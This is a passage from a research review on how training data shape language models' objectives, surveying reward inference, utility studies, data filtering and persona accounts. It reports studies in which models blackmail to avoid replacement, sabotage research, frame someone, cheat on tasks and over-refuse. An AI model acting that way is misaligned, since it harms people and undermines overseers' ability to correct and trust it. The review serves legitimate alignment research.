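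Their tests measured performance, not goals, so they don't show that flat solutions have better objectives. In Soligo and colleagues' comparison, the broadly misaligned solution was more stable than the narrow one, so a preference for flatness can also favour a bad objective.

### Counting everything that went into training

One could still defend the claim that training data determine the objective by counting more things as training data. In the cheese experiment, models learned different values from identical fine-tuning examples, but they had trained on different documents beforehand. The students that were affected differently by identical numbers also differed in their starting weights or the order of their pretraining data.

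The claim has to be true if it lists enough of what goes into training. A training run is a computer program, and it produces the same weights each time if it has the same data in the same order, the same starting weights, architecture, optimiser and settings, and the same rounding of every calculation. Those weights determine the policy. But this is true of everything about a model, including its spelling mistakes, so the claim isn't informative about objectives in particular. Several items on the list also aren't data in the ordinary sense. And the policy still doesn't determine a reward function, because Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed planner fits the finished model as well as it fits any other.

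The experiments with Pythia provide a small counterexample to the stronger claim that the full collection of documents determines what a model pursues, whatever their order and the model's starting weights. In these experiments, two students start with the same weights and are pretrained on the same text, one in the teacher's order and the other in a shuffled order. After both are fine-tuned on the same numbers, the first usually has a much stronger preference for the teacher's favourite animal. Small agents in mazes also developed different preferences when researchers reversed the order of their two tasks.

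The order of training could matter more in capable models. In a discussion of the work by Li and colleagues, one reader argued that a model should learn its spec before it has a concept of itself. A model that already has an identity might take the documents as a description of a part to play. The cheese models were trained on their documents first, but for the tests with agents, the researchers started from models already trained as assistants. The documents worked in both cases, although neither experiment was designed to detect whether a model was only playing a part.

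A reader of the forum post on *Alignment Pretraining* doubted that order mattered and guessed that most of the benefit came from the documents' content. One of Tice and colleagues' comparisons supports this. A model that read about aligned AI throughout pretraining made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time after post-training. A model that read such documents only in the last 1% of its base training did so 15.2% of the time, which is nearly the same effect from about a tenth as much of this text.

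The experiments still support the claim that, with everything else held constant, documents that attach a value to an ambiguous behaviour make a model more likely to adopt that value. The size of the shift depends on the later training. It is unknown whether the documents also matter more than random differences between training runs at the scale of pretraining. Finding out would require training several models on the same text in different orders, with different starting weights, and testing the values of each. Tice and colleagues trained one model for each condition, and each run took about 20,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s.

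## Attempts to infer the objective of a finished model

In the experiments above, researchers controlled the training and knew what was in the data. An auditor usually gets a finished model and has to work backwards from its behaviour. One approach is to apply inverse reinforcement learning to the model's outputs. The auditor chooses a family of simple reward functions and looks for one that scores those outputs above some alternatives. A good fit is informative because a reward from a simple family can fail to fit, whereas the model's implicit reward always fits.

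### Recovering a reward for non-toxic text

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt in *Insights from the Inverse*. They used reinforcement learning to make two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million weights, write less toxic text. A toxicity classifier supplied the reward, so they knew what they were trying to recover.

Researchers paired a non-toxic text $o^+$ from a model trained to reduce toxicity with a toxic text $o^-$ that the model produced for the same prompt before this training. A frozen language model turns each text into a list of numbers $h(o)$, and the inferred reward is a weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant, $\hat R(o)=w^\top h(o)+b$. Fitting adjusts the weights to raise $\hat R(o^+)-\hat R(o^-)$. The loss changes twice as fast with this difference when the toxic text scores higher.

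The inferred rewards classified 84.15% of test sentences correctly for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger one, slightly more than the original reward did. That is a good result for a toxicity filter but a little odd for an attempt to recover the training reward, because a perfect copy would misclassify the same sentences as the original.

Joselowitz and colleagues then trained the models again with the inferred reward in place of the original:

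| Training | Toxicity probability, 70M | Toxicity probability, 410M |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 12.38% | 23.65% |
| Original reward | 6.71% | 22.16% |
| Inferred reward | 6.15% | 22.29% |

The smaller model gives better evidence. The original reward barely changed the larger model, so almost any reward that did no harm would have matched its effect.

The researchers also kept the reward from each of 60 passes through the data. Eight of these rewards classified text about equally well but scored it differently. Some mainly penalised toxic text, while others mainly rewarded non-toxic text. Joselowitz and colleagues see this as a strength, since a developer can choose the reward that suits the task. But an auditor who wants to know which reward the model pursues faces the identifiability problem again. The auditor also has to suspect toxicity beforehand to sort the examples by it, so the method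 is unlikely to reveal an objective nobody has thought of.

### The Alignment Auditor

Several of the same researchers later replaced the single reward with a probability distribution over rewards. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, again compared a detoxified model with its baseline, using continuations of about 20 tokens. The reward is a weighted sum $\theta^\top\phi(o)$ of text features $\phi(o)$, taken from a frozen language model. The probability that the detoxified model's text is the better of a pair is

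$$P(o^+\succ o^-\mid\theta)=\sigma\!\left(\alpha\,\theta^\top\big(\phi(o^+)-\phi(o^-)\big)\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. The auditor starts with a broad bell curve for every weight in $\theta$ and updates it by Bayes' rule. The data arrive in five rounds, and the result of each round is the starting point for the next. The logarithm of the determinant of the covariance matrix measures how widely the remaining rewards are spread, and lower values mean a narrower distribution.

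| Llama-3.2-1B | One round | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Log-determinant | −196 | −897 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 75.97% | 75.24% |

With Llama-3.1-8B, the inferred reward ranked 77.3% of the pairs correctly. On a separate helpfulness data set, the two models' figures were 72.5% and 72.9%.

The researchers then trained the baseline model with the average of the final distribution as the reward. Its toxicity fell about as much as with the original classifier. When they used the reward from the first round, the model learned to write fragments such as "Edit. And", which avoid toxic words but make no sense. Rewards from the later rounds didn't cause this.

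Bou and colleagues also report that uncertainty about a text's reward rises with the text's distance from the training data, with a correlation of 0.989. A linear reward almost guarantees this. If the weights have variances $\sigma_i^2$, the variance of the reward is $\sum_i\sigma_i^2\phi_i(o)^2$, which grows as the features move away from their average of zero. High uncertainty is useful for spotting unfamiliar texts, but it doesn't show whether the reward has the right form.

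### Narrowing within a family of rewards

Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among the candidate rewards that the auditor included at the start, so a distribution over linear rewards can become very narrow without ruling out any reward outside the linear family.

Suppose the auditor's only feature is agreement with the user, and the model under audit chooses the agreeing reply over a disagreeing one in 80% of pairs. With $\alpha=1$, the estimated weight on agreement settles near $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. Its standard error is about $2.5/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ pairs, which is 0.25 after 100 pairs and 0.025 after 10,000. But a model whose objective rewards only truth would produce the same data if users were right 80% of the time. The auditor would then become almost certain of a weight on agreement that isn't in the model's objective. Adding a feature for truth would expose the mistake, because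 that feature would predict the model's choice in every pair.

The Alignment Auditor's accuracy stayed near 75% while the distribution narrowed. Some errors are probably unavoidable, since both texts in a pair can be harmless. Others may come from features the linear reward lacks. Fitting a more flexible reward to the same pairs would help separate the two explanations. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that linear rewards are restrictive for complex behaviour and suggest trying richer families.

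The log-determinant also exaggerates the narrowing, because it sums contributions from every reward weight. If the features are the full internal state of Llama-3.2-1B, there are 2,048 weights, and a fall of 701 makes the typical weight's standard deviation only about 16% smaller. The paper treats the 8-billion-parameter model's lower value (−1,285) as a sign that larger models' rewards are easier to identify. But that model's state has 4,096 numbers, so its average per weight is −0.31, compared with −0.44 for the smaller model.

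Retraining is a stronger check than narrowing because it tests whether the reward produces the right behaviour. But it measures only toxicity on one kind of prompt, so two rewards that agree on those prompts would both pass even if they led to different behaviour elsewhere.

### Describing a reward in plain language

A list of 2,048 weights also tells a reader little about what the reward favours. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, describe a program called Obj-Disco that writes the objectives out in words. It needs the scores from the reward used in training and a series of checkpoints from the same training run. It approximates the reward for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ by

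$$r(x,y)\approx\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i\,r_i(x,y)$$

Each $r_i$ is the score that a language model gives the response on one objective, such as "increase response length and verbosity".

The program finds the objectives one at a time. It picks prompts where the objectives found so far explain the reward badly, and shows another language model how the responses to those prompts changed from checkpoint to checkpoint. That model proposes short descriptions of the change. The program keeps the proposal that most reduces the remaining error, provided several other models score it consistently and the score follows a smooth trend over training. It then repeats the process on the part of the reward that is still unexplained.

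Obj-Disco's main reported result is that it captures more than 90% of reward behaviour. To get this figure, the researchers trained a new model on the discovered objectives and divided its score on the original reward by the score of a model trained on that reward directly. The formula doesn't subtract the model's score before training. If that was 0.8 and training on the original reward raised it to 1.0, a model trained on the discovered objectives that reached 0.9 would be credited with 90%, despite making only half the improvement. Adding a constant to every reward would also change the percentage without changing which responses the reward favours.

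Results were more modest in a test with people. Participants saw a response from the original trained model and picked the most similar of four other responses. They picked the one from the model trained on Obj-Disco's objectives 35.6% of the time and the one from the untrained model 20.6% of the time. Guessing would select each 25% of the time.

Obj-Disco found incentives that the developers of a reward model presumably didn't intend. Chen and colleagues trained a model with a public reward model for helpfulness and ran Obj-Disco 34 times. In 58.8% of the runs, it listed a misaligned objective, such as "increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts". Asking a language model for objectives in one step never produced a misaligned one. In one run, the researchers replaced such an objective with its opposite and trained the model again, and ten further runs found no misaligned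 objective.

However, the lists vary between runs. For the same reward, one run's list included an incentive to be more permissive about illegal acts, and another's included a small incentive to endorse them less. The researchers acknowledge this randomness, which makes a single list weak evidence about any one objective on it.

Even a perfect list would describe the reward used in training, and a model may pursue something else. The coin agent was rewarded for reaching the coin, yet it ignored coins once they moved. Obj-Disco is somewhat better than that comparison suggests, because it bases its proposals on how the model's actual responses change between checkpoints. But those are responses to prompts like the ones in training, where a goal and its substitutes lead to similar responses.

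### Preferences inferred from choices

Another way to study a finished model is to ask it to choose. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. The models had to say which they preferred. The researchers then gave each outcome $x$ an average utility $m_x$ and a variance $v_x$, chosen so that the model's probability of preferring $x$ to $y$ came close to

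$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_x-m_y}{\sqrt{v_x+v_y}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ stands for the cumulative normal distribution. If a model's choices went in circles, no set of utilities would fit them well.

A utility function fitted the choices of larger models better. In the largest models, less than 1% of sampled triples of options showed circular preferences. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, these models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. The fitted utilities also implied that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

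The utilities of different models also became more alike as the models became more capable. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that overlapping pretraining data caused this, which would support the claim that data shape a model's values. But the models may also have had similar fine-tuning, and the comparison doesn't separate its effect from that of pretraining. To separate them, an experiment would have to change the pretraining text and keep the fine-tuning the same.

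The main criticism is that the choices depend on how the question is put. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked five models survey questions about values. Reversing the order of the possible answers, or asking for a number instead of the answer's text, often moved the answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the human survey. In a separate case study, the ranking of lives by country did not replicate when the model could say it was indifferent. A forced choice can make a slight preference look strong, because at temperature 0 a model that leans 51 to 49 towards one answer gives it every time. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) likewise finds that using a single wording hides inconsistencies in models' moral preferences.

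Mazeika and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They asked each question with the options in both orders and averaged the results, so a model that always picks the first option is scored as indifferent. This removes the effect of order, but the model still can't choose indifference as an answer.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested the preferences differently. They took 100 outcomes from the earlier study, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 unrelated statements. A model passes one of these comparisons if it never chooses a better version less often than a worse one. Across 16 set-ups, the average pass rate was 59.5%. Yet when shown two versions of the same outcome side by side, the models chose the better one 97.3% of the time.

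One small dip among the seven versions is enough to fail the test, and on average the choices came close to rising steadily. However, choices that don't change at all also pass. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, at 80.1%, but its choices changed little from one version to the next, so part of its score may come from insensitivity to the differences.

The failures were most common for religion and personal freedom, and least common for life and species. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training text. If so, the data influence a model's preferences, but the model learns a mixture of conflicting opinions rather than a single ranking.

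### Preferences that don't motivate

Even a stable ranking might predict only the answers to questions about preferences. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether it predicts anything else. The utilities they fitted for seven models predicted 94.4% of further choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt promised that if the text won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that was either high or low in that model's ranking. Three other language models judged the texts without seeing the promise.

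| Difference between the two prompts | Judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort or none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or none | 40.5% |

The models did not write better texts when promised outcomes they ranked highly. The result for effort shows that they could have written better texts and that the judges would have noticed. The promised outcome did affect their writing, since they wrote worse texts when winning would fund something harmful. The researchers chose these harmful outcomes because training had probably taught models to avoid them.

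This is strong evidence that the fitted utilities are not effective objectives in the sense used here, because they fail to predict behaviour in a new kind of situation. The models may have behaved this way partly because they didn't believe in the sponsor, but then they should have disregarded the harmful outcomes too.

### A utility inside the model

Mazeika and colleagues also looked for utilities in the models' internal activations. They trained linear probes, which are simple statistical models, to predict an outcome's utility from the language model's activations while it processed a description of that outcome. In larger models, the probes' predictions accounted for the models' choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did.

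This evidence of an internally represented value is suggestive, but a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. A model trained on human writing also needs to represent how good or bad people would find an outcome simply to predict what they will write about it, much as the chess models kept track of who was winning. To show that the model uses this representation as a goal, researchers would have to change the activations and see whether the model's actions changed across unrelated tasks. Zhou and Ackerman's results give some reason to expect a small effect on writing.

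### Measuring how goal-directed a model is

The methods so far assume that there is an objective to find. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a measure of how strongly behaviour points to a given goal, expressed as a utility function $U$. For each achievable level of expected utility, it takes the most random policy that reaches that level. The score is how much better the best of these policies predicts the actual behaviour than random prediction does.

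Take the assistant with a mistaken user, and let $U$ be 1 for correcting the user and 0 for agreeing. If the assistant corrects with probability $q$, the best prediction is also $q$, and the score is

$$q\ln q+(1-q)\ln(1-q)+\ln 2$$

| How often the assistant corrects | Score for the goal of truth |
|---|---|
| Always | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| Never | 0.69 |

The score measures how well a goal predicts behaviour, so an agent that always acts against the goal, achieving the lowest possible utility, also gets the top score. For example, an assistant that never corrects anyone gets the top score for truth. An auditor therefore has to check separately whether the agent achieves high or low utility. If the auditor looks only at conversations in which users are right, truth and agreement get the same score, just as they fit the same training data.

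*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) tests whether a model fully uses its abilities, as estimated from smaller tasks, to pursue a goal given in its prompt. Most of the models tested did not use them fully. This measure is useful for predicting how well an agent will carry out instructions, but it provides little evidence about goals that come from training data, because the goal comes from the prompt.

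*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. It criticises the definition based on prediction and argues that researchers who look for goals in a model's internal states have trouble defining what counts as a goal. The criticism has some force, since the score above depends on which utility functions and situations the observer picks. But the observer's choice of goal still leads to predictions that can turn out false, as they did for the goal of reaching coins.

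### Whether a language model has an objective at all

Researchers who accept all of these results can still disagree about whether "objective" is the right word for what was measured. Three views are common, and they differ on whether training data determine the objective.

The first view is that a language model simulates characters. Ajayi and colleagues trace this view to work by Shanahan and others, who describe a model as holding many possible characters and beginning to play one of them in a conversation. On this view, the pretraining data determine the range of characters, and fine-tuning and the prompt determine which are likely. The model itself has no objective beyond continuing the text, so a question about its goal is a question about a character in a certain context.

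Turner (2022) defends the second view in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that an agent need not want reward or even represent it. Training leaves behind habits of thought and action, each tied to the circumstances in which it was useful. Turner's argument is about reinforcement learning, but the loss in SFT also changes a model without the model having to seek a low loss. On this view, predicting what a model will pursue requires knowing the loss, the data, and what the model was already doing when it was trained on each example.

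The third view is that capable agents are usefully described as optimisers, whatever goes on inside them. Mazeika and colleagues come closest to this view, arguing that models increasingly act to maximise their utilities. If they are right, a model has a definite objective, and a small ambiguity in the training data could affect its behaviour everywhere.

| View | What training data determine | What it predicts |
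|---|---|---|
| Simulated characters | The range of characters and how likely each one is | The apparent goal changes with the role in the prompt |
| Reinforced habits | Which behaviour training strengthens, depending on the order of training | Different situations bring out different goals |
| Optimiser | One set of preferences, together with inductive bias | The same preferences guide choices, writing and action, more so in more capable models |

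The experiment with insecure code supports the first view, at least for base models, because the rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on which speaker's turns the model was writing. Consistent preferences are also compatible with this view, because a well-defined character would have them too. Ajayi and colleagues also cite findings that characters correspond to stable representations inside models. A character that appears in almost every conversation would be hard to distinguish from an objective of the model.

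The maze agents fit the second view well, since reversing the order of two tasks changed what they valued. The gap between the preferences models express and the effort they make also fits this view, because choosing between outcomes and writing a good essay are different activities, and a habit learned for one need not affect the other.

The evidence for the third view is more mixed. Mazeika and colleagues found that preferences became more consistent in larger models, but Ajayi and colleagues found no such pattern within the GPT-5.4 family. The mid-sized model passed 54.1% of their comparisons and the largest 41.3%. Letting models reason in writing first raised pass rates for the GPT-5.4 models but lowered the rate for GLM-4.5. If the third view is right, models should also work harder for outcomes they prefer. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, none of the 28 combinations of model and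 task showed a reliable effect of this kind.

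## Studies of released models and their training data

Most of the experiments so far used training data about one subject, such as cheese, birds or insecure code. Developers train released models in several stages on hundreds of thousands of examples about the wide range of things people ask, so studies of these models can show which effects survive in a realistic mixture. But companies rarely publish their data, so outsiders can't check the results, and they change many things at once between models, so few comparisons isolate the effect of one change. The Olmo models are an exception, because their developer, the research institute Ai2, publishes the data, the intermediate checkpoints and the training recipes.

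### Which training stage matters in Gemini

Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (June 2026) compares two versions each of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. One version received only supervised fine-tuning after pretraining, while the other was the production model, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. The tests covered ethical dilemmas, awareness of being tested, unsafe replies, needless refusals, and cheating on a task that required speeding up an algorithm. The researchers also ran both versions on 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users.

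The scores were very similar, which the team had not expected. They conclude that pretraining and SFT together cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties, but warn that this may not hold for other model families or later versions of Gemini.

The comparison doesn't separate the effects of pretraining from those of SFT, since all the models had been through both stages. It also doesn't rule out an indirect effect of reinforcement learning. If another model wrote the replies in the SFT data, that model may have learned its habits through reinforcement learning, and SFT would then pass them on.

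*Where do LLM values come from* follows an Olmo 3 model through every stage of training, using 43,960 questions that each set two values against each other. The model's ranking of 265 values changed most during supervised fine-tuning on instructions and preference training, and least during reinforcement learning. The researchers suspect that reinforcement learning changed the ranking little because it rewarded only answers that a program could check. A developer who rewards politeness or caution at that stage might see a larger effect.

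### Dropping examples and replacing them

If SFT is the source of an unwanted trait, the obvious remedy is to remove the examples that show it and train again. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that this often works surprisingly poorly. The researchers studied three traits that Gemini has after SFT alone:

| Trait | Test |
|---|---|
| Negative emotion | Tell the model repeatedly that it is wrong, and rate the emotion in its replies from 0 to 10 |
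| Date confusion | Ask for summaries of documents dated 2026, and count how often the model doubts that it is 2026 |
| Blackmail | Place the model in a highly contrived scenario where it can blackmail someone, and count how often it does |

They considered seven explanations for the failure of filtering:

- Mild examples of the trait slip past the filter, and the model generalises from them.
- The replies pass on the trait even though their content is unrelated to it, as in subliminal learning.
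- Some examples identify the assistant as Gemini, and the model adopts what it learned about Gemini in pretraining.
- The examples that remain still fit best with an assistant that has the trait.
- The prompts don't cover the test situations, so the model falls back on pretraining.
- Certain prompts produce the trait whoever writes the replies.
- Pretraining has fixed the trait, and no SFT data would remove it.

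To narrow these down, the researchers fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo's SFT data and varied the teacher, the model that wrote the replies. The original replies in Olmo's data came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Other versions used replies from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1.

The student still showed date confusion and blackmail when trained on Gemini's replies, but not when trained on Olmo's replies to the same prompts. The replies must therefore have caused the difference, which rules out the last three explanations for these traits. Negative emotion, however, fell when the prompts changed, and the choice of teacher had no significant effect on it, so its cause is probably something specific to Gemini's own SFT data.

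The researchers then changed the replies to only some of the prompts. For date confusion they picked the 734 prompts where a reply mentioned a date, and for blackmail the 540 where a reply involved role-play. Gemini's replies to these prompts produced the trait even when all the other replies came from Olmo's data, and the reverse combination removed it. But dropping these prompts and keeping Gemini's other replies had almost no effect on the trait.

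Bayesian reasoning shows how this can happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the other 9,266 examples favour by 20 to 1 an assistant that doubts the date. Each reply to a date prompt then shifts the odds by 1%, towards doubt if Gemini wrote it and away from doubt if another teacher did.

| The 734 date prompts | Odds that the assistant doubts the date | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Keep Gemini's replies | About 30,000 to 1 | Over 99.9% |
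| Drop the prompts | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| Use the other teacher's replies | 1 to 74 | 1% |

Dropping the prompts removes some evidence that the assistant has the trait but adds none against it, and the rest of the data still suggest that it does. Google DeepMind leaves open whether they suggest this by implying a certain character or just by containing milder examples of the trait.

The team also counts the results as evidence against subliminal learning, because the teacher and the student started from different weights. That argument is somewhat less convincing now that Tang and colleagues have found weak transfer between Pythia models with different starting weights. A better argument is that students showed less date confusion and more blackmail than their teachers, so they didn't simply copy their teachers' scores.

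The blackmail result is harder to interpret. The researchers think Gemini blackmails because it tends to role-play, but nearly every subset of Gemini's replies they tried affected the blackmail rate. Gemini's replies to just 89 prompts that one of the models had refused, less than 1% of the data, were enough to raise it. A readiness to role-play may be part of the cause, but Gemini's other replies evidently contribute too.

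### Filtering in an open model

Olmo's public data allow a more systematic test of filtering. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on about 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviors that appeared, including using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue, leaning liberal, and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behavior, they used several standard methods to rank the examples by how much they seemed to contribute to it, then removed the top 10% or 25% and trained again.

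For nearly every habit, filtering the training data worked no better than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top 10% didn't make the model say it any less. Deleting the bold formatting from every training example didn't reduce the use of bold either. Filtering did reduce one habit, refusing harmful requests.

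A faulty ranking could explain these failures, so Rosser and Lee tested the same methods on a case where they knew the cause. They trained a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless ones, and 18.7% of its answers were misaligned. Removing the 6,000 examples that a language model judged most responsible reduced this to 0%, compared with 13.9% for removing 6,000 at random. The methods can therefore find a cause concentrated in particular examples, which suggests that the habits in the main experiment probably have no such cause.

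Training on coding problems alone brought out most of the same habits, although such problems rarely call for political opinions or sympathy. Rosser and Lee think the model had already learned these habits as part of being an assistant, since its midtraining included conversations and written reasoning. SFT of almost any kind then made it act as an assistant more consistently. Refusal did not increase after training on code, which suggests that the model learned to refuse from specific SFT examples.

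The experiment was small, and the fine-tuned model gave a usable answer only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the released model. Part of the apparent change in each habit came from the model getting better at answering questions. Filtering also worked somewhat better on a version of Olmo that had skipped midtraining, as we would expect if midtraining had supplied the habits.

### Tracing behaviour to preference data

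Preference training data gives researchers more information, because each example pairs a preferred response with a rejected one. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used these pairs to predict, before training, what a model would learn. They studied Dolci, Ai2's data set of about 260,000 pairs, using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activations into features people can often interpret. They predicted that training would strengthen features that were more active in the preferred responses than in the rejected ones.

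The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the pairs and measured how its responses changed. Predictions for groups of features across the whole data set accounted for 90% of the variation in the changes ($R^2=0.9$). Predictions about particular kinds of prompt, many of which made up only about 0.1% of the data, accounted for 58% of the variation. The test prompts came from Dolci itself, so these figures mainly show that preference data determine behaviour on the prompts they cover, and are weaker evidence about behaviour in new situations.

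Some predictions did hold on separate tests. The analysis indicated that training on Dolci would make models more willing to answer harmful requests, and standard safety tests confirmed this. In many of the pairs responsible for this, the prompt presents a harmful request as fiction, and the preferred response complies while the rejected one refuses. Other groups of pairs led the model to invent web links on sensitive topics and to flatter users who ask nonsensical physics questions. One group rewarded stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, a behavior that evaluators would be unlikely to test for.

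Goodfire's earlier *Probe-Based Data Attribution* shows most clearly what happens when researchers trace a behavior to training examples and then change those examples. After preference training, OLMo 2 7B complied with harmful requests that included a writing instruction, such as a word limit. It had refused these requests before that training. The researchers took 150 such prompts and averaged the difference in the model's internal activations between complying and refusing. They then ranked all 378,000 training pairs by how closely the difference between the preferred and rejected responses matched this average, changed the data, and repeated the training.

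| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap "preferred" and "rejected" in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove the data from the four worst of 20 source models | 84% |

Swapping the labels worked better than removing the pairs, much as replacing Gemini's replies worked better than dropping them, but swapping slightly lowered the model's mathematics score. Removal also worked fairly well here, unlike in Gemini, probably because the data also contained pairs that rewarded refusal. The model could still learn to refuse from these once the opposing pairs were gone, whereas dropping the date prompts left Gemini with hardly any examples about dates.

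*Where do LLM values come from* raises a difficulty for all such tracing. For any behaviour, some training examples rank highest and others lowest, but the ranking doesn't explain why the first group prevailed. The researchers tried to predict changes in values from the average of a whole data set. They did better than chance but call the results somewhat inconclusive, since much of what they predicted was whether the model would refuse more. When a data set of faulty code changed a model's values, a method that used only the text failed to predict the change, while one that used the model's activations had moderate success. The effect of the data therefore depended on how the model represented them.

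Bhalla and colleagues also tried to prevent unwanted changes during training. Their most successful method for harmful requests subtracts a score for the unwanted feature, $s(x,y)$, from the reward:

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,s(x,y)$$

By the formula for the best policy, this multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{-\lambda s/\beta}$, before rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. If the original reward would make a model comply 80% of the time, and complying scores 1 and refusing scores 0, then setting $\lambda/\beta=\ln 4$ lowers compliance to 50%. Across models with 7 to 70 billion weights, only this method fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. Inoculation prompting brought no consistent improvement.

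The calculation assumes that features are independent, but often they aren't. For example, penalising bold type also reduced tables and emoji. Of four behaviours tied to particular prompts, only the invented links fell by a statistically significant amount. The odd fan fiction persisted after the researchers filtered out the preference pairs that rewarded it, and they later found a much larger group of similar stories in the SFT data. Researchers who analyse only one training stage can therefore miss the main source of a behaviour.

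### Demonstrations and reasons in Claude's training

Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail in tests where they faced replacement. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, while the tests required the model to act on its own with tools. They think the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way pretraining text about AI would. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation.

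The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several data sets and averaged the rate of misaligned actions over three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data | Amount (tokens) | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also discusses its ethical reasons | About 29 million | About 3% |
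| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | About 1% |

Every demonstration in the second row shows the right action in a situation very like the tests, yet the improvement was small. In some of these transcripts, the assistant ignored the chance to misbehave, which could mean that it rejects blackmail on principle or that it was busy with its task. Being busy is a much less plausible explanation for a response that explains why blackmail would be wrong.

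The advice data are the best evidence that the effect extends beyond the trained scenarios. In those conversations the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, whereas in the tests the model itself has to act. The model trained on advice also did best overall on a broader automated assessment of alignment. Training on scenarios similar to the tests generalized less well. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training.

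The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons, however, because the better responses may have differed in other ways too. To get them, the researchers gave the model extra instructions about honesty, transparency and respect for rules, and removed these instructions before training. For the advice data, the most important step was having Claude rewrite each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of the character Claude should have. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19%. A cleaner test would keep the actions and the length the same and replace the reasons with irrelevant ones. Li and colleagues did find that explanations in a model spec helped more than extra rules, which makes the researchers' interpretation more plausible.

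Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about admirable AI characters, also lowered the blackmail rate, from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The advantage of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. OpenAI found that the effects of its documents mostly faded at that stage. But its reinforcement learning covered mathematics, coding and reasoning, while Anthropic's rewarded harmlessness, which the documents also encouraged. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

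### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose a general reason why such different data can affect the same behaviour. They start from the view that a language model simulates characters it learned in pretraining, and they treat later training as evidence about which of these characters the assistant is. For a character $c$ and training examples with prompts $x_i$ and replies $y_i$, the idea amounts to

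$$P(c\mid\text{data})\;\propto\;P(c)\prod_i P(y_i\mid x_i,c)$$

Pretraining supplies the prior over characters, $P(c)$, and each example favours the characters who would be likely to give that reply. Emergent misalignment fits this account, because a malicious character is more likely than a well-meaning one to insert insecure code into a program without being asked. The account would also explain why removing a few hundred of Gemini's replies changes little, since the thousands that remain still favour the same character.

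Marks and colleagues cite a study of GPT-4o in which a single internal feature strongly controlled emergent misalignment. The same feature was active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Fine-tuning apparently increased the model's use of a feature it already had.

Other results fit this account less well. The three Gemini traits responded differently to the same changes, which counts against a single fixed "Gemini" character that explains them all. In Tice and colleagues' main experiment, a model pretrained on extra text about misaligned AI behaved better after post-training than one pretrained on ordinary data, though the account suggests the opposite. Li, Dai and colleagues found that misalignment weakens with distance from the training data, which also counts against a character that behaves the same way everywhere.

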